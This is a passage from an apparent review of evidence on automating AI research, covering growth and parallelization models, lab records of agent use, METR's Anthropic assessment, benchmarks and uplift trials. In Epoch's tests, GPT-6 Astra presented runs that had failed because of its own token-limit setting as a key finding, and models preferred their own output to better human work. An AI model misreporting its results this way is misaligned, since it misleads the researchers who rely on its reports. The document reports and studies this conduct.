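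In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce runaway growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

The disagreement is mostly about whether coverage will keep growing. Tadepalli's 60% is based on how long people needed for METR's tasks, which are mainly software, and it assumes that longer tasks are just harder versions of shorter ones. An experiment on live mice may take months because the biological processes take that long, and an agent that can complete a month-long programming project won't necessarily be able to run it. It is reasonable to assume that coverage will keep growing in AI research, but in biology that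 growth requires robots, instruments and faster ways of testing as well as better models.

### Work that cannot happen all at once

Equation 8 contains another assumption that favours fast progress. The budget D enters as a simple multiple, so doubling it always doubles the speed of progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this does not hold, even when AI can do all of the research.

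Doubling the inputs to research speeds it up only to the extent that the work can be done in parallel. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least build a second copy of itself and make twice as many robots. A research institute that doubles its inputs may only make the same discovery twice, and a second blueprint for the same robot adds nothing.

Standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort through the exponent λ, but in those models enough researchers can still produce any rate of progress. Trammell considers this implausible. A robot factory's productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join it, because someone has to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. His variant of the standard equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* was an early form of this idea.

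In the newer model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the raw inputs and the amount of inputs that current "parallelization technology" can put to use. This technology includes anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine work, such as software that organises teams of agents, or a good simulator of the factory that lets engineers test many changes at once. Trammell thinks it has usually improved fast enough for the number of researchers to be the tighter limit. Automation could reverse that by multiplying researchers very quickly.

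What happens after AI research is fully automated then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual models hold, and so do their forecasts of an explosion.
- If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the general level of technology, an explosion still comes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

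Trammell's model adds a condition for the feedback loop of AI improving AI, beyond the one that Eth and Davidson express as r. A loop on fixed hardware still fades if r is below 1, but an r above 1 does not by itself determine the outcome.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. One is that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. If a training method needs five rounds of testing and each takes ten days, the work takes 50 days with ten agents or ten million. More computers let researchers run more of these sequences in parallel, but shortening a sequence requires faster chips or a better method. Researchers also can't skip the sequence by testing every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values.

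The other reason is coordination. A million automated researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and spread themselves sensibly across the promising directions.

### Are automated researchers easier to coordinate?

Trammell accepts that AI agents would avoid many of the problems of adding human researchers. New copies of an agent can start with everything the others know, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found competitors. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he adds that an AI company could build larger minds instead of more of them, so that a project no longer has to be split among people who each understand only a small part of it. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the number of agents keeps multiplying, it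 could still exceed this higher limit, and raising the limit would not shorten experiments that must happen in order.

Small experiments suggest that teams of agents share information easily but struggle to divide up work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents rewrote a software library in low-level code and could read one another's notes and results. Within 13 minutes, two agents had duplicated each other's work on two features, the second time even though one had posted a note claiming the work. Assigned roles helped in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote programs for graphics chips that ran with 1.3% to 33.9% less delay than those from agents that only shared results.

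The gains from adding agents vary a lot between tasks. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four agents working in parallel with a single agent. The four scored 21% higher on an optimisation problem from a programming contest, but did no better at improving the training of a small language model. Progress levelled off even when the agents could communicate, though occasionally clearing their working history restarted it. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the largest team was never the best, and on one task the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine. Parallel work clearly helped in *ENPIRE* (2026), where agents trained robots to carry out physical tasks and found a reliable method much sooner when there were more of them. But each added agent came with its own robot, so the amount of equipment increased along with the number of agents.

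All these teams are much smaller than the millions in Amodei's essay, and better software for organising them could change the results quickly. Still, the current results support Trammell's point that coordination is a technology that somebody has to develop.

Better coordination affects Jones's ceilings less. Agents that waste less effort become more productive at the tasks they already do, but if those are half the tasks and θ = −1, the gain can never bring more than a fourfold speed-up. Coordination raises the ceiling only where managing a project is one of the tasks that people do now, because AI that manages well can then do a larger share of the tasks.

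### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies are easy to coordinate because they all start out alike, but this also makes their errors alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

There is good evidence that even different models tend to err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors all correlate at r, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging those of n ÷ (1 + (n−1) × r) independent forecasters. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, which is about 1.3 at the models' correlation of 0.77 and five at 0.2, the middle of the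 human range.

These were older models, but more capable ones may not differ more from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models are wrong, accurate ones agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, and models from the same company agree more often than models from different companies. Copies of a single model would presumably agree at least as often.

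How much additional agents help research depends heavily on whether anyone can check their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. When there is a quick and reliable test, as in much of mathematics, only one agent needs to succeed. When validation is slow, the agents have to choose what to test, and a shared bias can lead them all in the wrong direction.

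Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses in two fields and found that the answers converged. They suspect that training models to give answers people like pushes the models towards the consensus, so that agents looking for a better battery material, for example, may keep returning to familiar families of compounds.

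In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found no such narrowing in methods. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyze the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex's methods varied as much as those of human research teams given the same question. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex, and both agents' estimates were broadly in line with those of the human teams.

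The two results are compatible, because Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the question and the data, whereas Bisht and colleagues asked the models what to investigate. Copies may vary enough in how they carry out a project but still pick too few different projects. Trammell expects that teams of AI researchers could eventually be more diverse than human ones, because developers can retrain a neural network far more easily than anyone can change a human brain.

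### Measuring the limit on parallel work

Trammell says that how fast parallelization technology improves is an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed time. The time is fixed because progress also slows over longer periods as the easy ideas run out, and the experiment has to separate that slowdown from the effect of crowding. Researchers could find the population size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then improve the coordination software and measure how much that size changes.

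Parts of Trammell's proposed experiment have already been done. The company Prime Intellect has run agents on a NanoGPT task and found large differences between models, though none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. That experiment compares models, whereas Trammell's would vary the number of agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve for performance against the number of agents and their running time, with diminishing returns to both. But the curve's formula assumes that performance approaches 100% with enough agents, so it cannot show whether performance levels off below that.

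### From ideas to use

Jones and Trammell both model how research produces ideas, but economic growth also depends on what happens to those ideas afterwards. Jones calls one part of this a double bottleneck. If half of the economy's sectors became ten times as productive and the rest did not change, the economy as a whole, calculated as a harmonic mean, would be only 1.8 times as productive. To transform the economy, AI would have to speed up most fields of research.

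*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank the Economic Innovation Group, goes further and questions whether a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to ideas becoming harder to find. The think tank relies instead on newer research by Teresa Fort and four co-authors, who used more than four decades of data on companies' research spending, patents and growth. They found that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that an idea still adds about as much to the growth of the company that has it. Instead, the growth common to all companies, whatever their ideas, has fallen.

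Fort and her co-authors do not identify the cause of the decline. The Economic Innovation Group suggests possible causes, including the slower spread of new methods from leading companies to others and the slower growth of the labour force since the 1970s, which has reduced the rate at which people start companies. It also lists regulation and political influence, though the evidence for these is mixed. One study finds that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline, while another finds that market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate.

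If Fort and her co-authors are right, automated researchers would keep producing ideas for longer than Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply, but more of the benefit would stay with the companies that had the ideas first. These conclusions depend heavily on how well patents measure ideas, because a company can file more patents without discovering more. Company growth is also a narrow measure of what science achieves, since a cheap cure for a common disease could save many lives but add little to growth.

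## Records from AI laboratories on how much work agents do

The growth and bottleneck models both use the amount of research labour AI supplies as an input. AI companies are automating their own research first, so their internal records are the most direct evidence that the effective research workforce is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such records in 2026. The records leave little doubt that agents do a lot of work, but research progress is much harder to measure than activity.

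### Agent use at OpenAI

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. At the start of the year, the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, that figure had risen to more than $600 worth of agent use a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Before June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Since the heaviest users use more than ten times as much as the median researcher, that average probably describes few individual researchers well.

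In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. The intern would be a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's own measurements indicate that it has reached this goal. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification developed by Epoch AI. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel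 also fell. These declines are some of the better evidence in the account because they show agents replacing help that people used to give.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, even though the company had paused some training on safety grounds for two weeks from late July. However, OpenAI's computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, which allows more experiments with or without agents. The count therefore doesn't show how much of the increase is due to agents and how much to computing power.

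OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon spent redirecting the agent, so this figure doesn't show how much human time the agents saved. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have excluded much of the most open-ended research.

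The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises an update that OpenAI published on 18 November. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

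Agents' success also varies a lot by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

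### From agent-workdays to effective researchers

At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1, agents at a laboratory with 1,000 staff would supply 3,100 agent-workdays every day. The laboratory would gain 310 effective researchers if each agent-workday were worth a tenth of a human researcher's day, and 1,550 if it were worth half. At October's ratio of 5.7, the gains would be 570 and 2,850.

Nobody knows how much human work an agent-workday is equivalent to, and the amount probably differs greatly between tasks. An agent that watches a training run overnight may log more than a full agent-workday, although a person might have needed only a few quick checks. Failed runs and duplicated work also add hours without producing results.

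Agents can also be much faster than people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The company's model Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days of work. Two hours is a quarter of an agent-workday, so in this case an agent-workday was equivalent to eight to twelve human days. Companies have good reason to publish their most striking cases, so this one is a poor guide to the average.

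Supervising agents reduces the gain. If the 1,000 people in the imagined laboratory each spent a quarter of their time setting tasks for agents and checking the results, they would lose 250 researcher-days of their own work each day. At an exchange rate of a tenth, the net gain in August would be only 60 effective researchers.

OpenAI's definition of "researcher" also complicates the conversion, because it covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. An agent repairing a data pipeline for an infrastructure engineer therefore counts towards the 3.1. That work is necessary, but a laboratory with 310 more people doing it would differ from one with 310 more people choosing and interpreting experiments.

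Different measures of activity also grow at different speeds. OpenAI reported that the median use of Codex in its research department, measured by the text the agents generated, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a similarly steep recent trend in the value of that use at list prices. Between mid-August and October, the value of the median researcher's daily use quadrupled, while average running time per person did not quite double. None of these figures measures the growth in research, and OpenAI expects bottlenecks, including computing power, to make progress lag behind agent use.

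### How much faster staff think they work

Companies can ask staff how much more they get done with AI, which avoids having to convert agents' work into human work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

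Anthropic's code records support the same conclusion, but more weakly. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The closest figure for Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, covers the whole company, where AI generates 50% of new code (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

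Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each contribution to Codex's public code. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors did what the models estimated as more than 24 hours of such work on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

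That difference matters for surveys too. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and researchers, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build without AI, but the project didn't much need it.

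In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it probably wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time. The poll partly allowed for this by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

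People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. In an earlier METR study, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the 2026 survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey's sample is also weak, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and level of detail.

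According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI asked 101 people a different question for its November update: how much of their team's headcount would they give up for three months of access to the best agents? The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. However, respondents did not have to give up anyone, and a team can cope for three months without people it would miss later.

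### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Staff estimates concern individual work, which may speed up even if the laboratory as a whole does not. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how fast its models were improving, for the report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

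They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

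METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional speed, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

These speed-ups can be applied to the imagined laboratory of 1,000 people. The conversion for the measurement of progress uses λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated effort in the ideas production function.

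| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Effective researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount that OpenAI staff would trade, as reported by The Rundown AI | 1.7 times | About 670 |
| Value of work in the METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | 400 to 1,000 |
| Output in the Anthropic poll | 4 times | 3,000 |
| Progress in the METR assessment, with λ at 1 | 1.7 times | About 720 |
| Progress in the METR assessment, with λ at 0.75 | 1.7 times | About 1,060 |

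Apart from the poll, the estimates of the gain for a laboratory of 1,000 range from 400 to about 1,060 effective researchers. If OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays per person produced gains of that size, each agent-workday would be worth between 7% and 19% of a human day. The Anthropic poll implies about half a day. The calculation is rough because it mixes companies and months, but a tenth looks more plausible than a half. Even at a tenth, the laboratory would gain hundreds of effective researchers.

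Anthropic's measure of how much work Claude leads is also closer to the lower estimates. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In Benjamin Jones's model, with equal costs and θ at −1, doing 26% of the tasks for free would make progress at most 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, and the 26% is based partly on ratings by Claude itself.

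Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR writes that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Public statements can also differ from internal estimates. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher factor as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

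Another weakness is that benchmarks consist of tasks with clear goals and quick scoring, so progress may have sped up less in abilities that are harder to measure.

### Estimates for a fully automated laboratory

None of these records comes from a laboratory that has automated all of its research. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine one. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. There is enough computing power to run the copies, and computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent pace. The researchers estimated that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

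With λ at 0.75, the ideas production function would predict an initial speed-up of about 160 times. λ would have to be between about 0.1 and 0.44 to match the researchers' answers. Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to limit progress. One said experiments were already queued for computing power. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods work only at scale. For instance, training on human feedback works on GPT-3 but may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2.

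The researchers disagreed about how much the copies could improve each experiment. The copies could remove subtle errors, including well-run experiments that answer the wrong question, and stop unpromising runs early. One researcher thought choosing better experiments would help little, because skilled people already choose well and noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing more of those could help a lot.

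These are guesses about a hypothetical case from five people whom the interviewers knew through professional networks. The five made them in March 2024, before agents could do much research. If METR's estimate of a doubling is right, Anthropic has already reached the bottom of their range with far less than full automation, which suggests that full automation would give a speed-up of more than 2.

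### What companies could measure

Participants in a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. CSET warned in its report that new data may not settle this, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who thinks computing power limits progress can accept OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent-workdays and still expect that work to add little to progress.

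CSET nevertheless recommends collecting more data. Public knowledge depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and early transparency laws do not focus on the automation of AI research. OpenAI itself thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, to be read together because each has its own weaknesses. Several would fill specific gaps in the current records:

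- The division of computing power between research activities, and computing's share of research spending, would help separate growth in computing from growth in agents' work.
- Automated time tracking would show how long people spend supervising agents, though it raises privacy concerns.
- The rate of defects in AI-generated code and analyses, broken down by how closely people had checked them, would show how much of the output is usable.
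- The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance would measure progress directly.

They also suggest tracking the number of human researchers, since a fall could be a sign of automation. This would be a late signal, because the leading laboratories are still hiring fast, and agents could be doing a great deal of research before headcount stops growing.

The most direct way to estimate the exchange rate would be to give the same research tasks to people alone, agents alone and people working with agents. Chan and colleagues recommend such trials but expect them to be expensive, because a company has to recruit skilled researchers and have some of them work without AI. The results would also depend on the tasks chosen, since agents alone have an advantage on well-defined work that splits easily, and people working with agents have one on long, ambiguous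 projects.

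## Controlled comparisons of AI systems and human researchers

Some studies give the same tasks to agents and people, which allows a direct comparison that company records don't. The results depend heavily on the conditions. Agents work quickly but often stop improving early, so an agent may be ahead after two hours and behind after 40. Extra computing power lets either side win by running more experiments instead of choosing better ones. A person without a coding tool spends much of the time programming, so a fair test of research judgement gives both sides the same help with code. Work without a numerical score is difficult to grade. For a test built from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, Anthropic estimated that human researchers agree with the test's labels only 77% of the time. Results also depend on whether the agent is compared with a typical researcher or with the best of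 several.

### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) holds most of these conditions fixed. It measures experimental taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and protecting them against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one task left out of the benchmark. Its goal is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on that text predicts clean text in each language.

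The person or model under test describes an experiment, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes all the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results. The agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An average of three experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the baseline. The experts had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Each of 20 models made six attempts per task.

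To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores. The attempt that ended with that score counts as having used all 40 hours of chip time, and the other counts only the hours it took to first reach it. The model's compute multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's. If a model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If it finishes with a score the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. Once a model passes the expert's best score, further improvement no longer affects this ratio, so they compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 instead and convert the result into human units.

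The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results vary widely between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

The gains in final results are much smaller. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. It matched the expert in well under half the chip time but then improved only a little further, because progress on these tasks slows as the easy improvements run out. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The three-month figure therefore applies only to the speed at which models reach a given result.

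A multiplier of 2.3 means that putting Opus 5.5 in charge of the experiments has the same effect as making the chip 2.3 times as fast, not that one agent equals 2.3 researchers. This is valuable in a laboratory where experiments wait for computing power, the bottleneck many AI researchers expect.

### How much the clear scores help

All eight tasks have a quick, reliable score, which most frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

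The transcripts show some clear differences in judgement between the experts and Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell real gains from luck. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

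Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model sort 540 final submissions according to whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. The model classified none as inventions, and it found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either (20% were tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified), so the result is poor evidence that people are more original than models. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention.

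### Work without a ready-made score

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. Its graders marked the output manually against the standard they expect of employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, at 65% on average.

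*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

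One of the October mistakes shows why a partial score can be worth little. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran and the report had a conclusion, but the conclusion was false. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% may come from the easier marks, since models can suggest promising directions but struggle to turn them into experiments someone could run.

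The employee standard is demanding, because many first drafts by people would also need revision, but it is achievable. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Agents did far worse when they had to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. However, the human method is a published success, and most human teams starting from the same point would probably have fallen short of it too, though nobody knows how many.

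*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers the choice of problem more broadly, with over 90,000 proposals from six models in four research areas. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers in each field went on to pursue. They took up the same tasks and methods as the field but seldom arrived at its concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that the models had not spotted opportunities everyone else had missed. However, the reviewers were only predicting success, and experts can underrate unfamiliar ideas.

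### How long an agent stays good value

In *TasteVal*, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary. A laboratory could therefore buy 32 runs for the price of one expert attempt. How much more 32 runs are worth than one depends on whether they find different things.

METR (2026) proposes a measure for this, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person would make more on a larger one. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these cheaply, but they find little more in a second run that starts from the improved result. People work more slowly but keep finding improvements for longer.

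METR compared AI agents with human contributors on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or very roughly $2,500. It then started agents from a record set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, their horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, the equivalent of about 20 hours of a contributor's time at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when measured again, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

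These models are weaker than Opus 5.5, and newer ones may keep improving their results for longer. *TasteVal* provides some evidence of this, with 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improving after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Having a model reason for longer between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with Opus 5.0, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold and the cost rose 53%, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain.

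### Randomised trials with people using AI

Most researchers work with agents instead of competing against them. Randomised trials can measure the resulting uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. (Researchers use the same design to study AI help with dangerous tasks.)

METR ran the best-known trial in 2025, with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (abstract quoted in Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. In August 2025 it began a larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and it published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026).

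| Trial and participants | AI tools | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025, 16 developers, 246 tasks | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
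| From August 2025, 47 new developers | The same | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown in the first row is evidence about early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well, but it is almost no guide to the agents of late 2026. The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers them unreliable because so many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who liked using AI. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the estimates in the table.

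A newer design avoids part of this problem by letting everyone use AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models, so the gain over having no AI could be considerably larger. But the task again had a clear numerical goal, and everyone worked on the same one.

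A speed-up in coding also has to pass through the rest of a researcher's job. METR (2026) gives a formula for this:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

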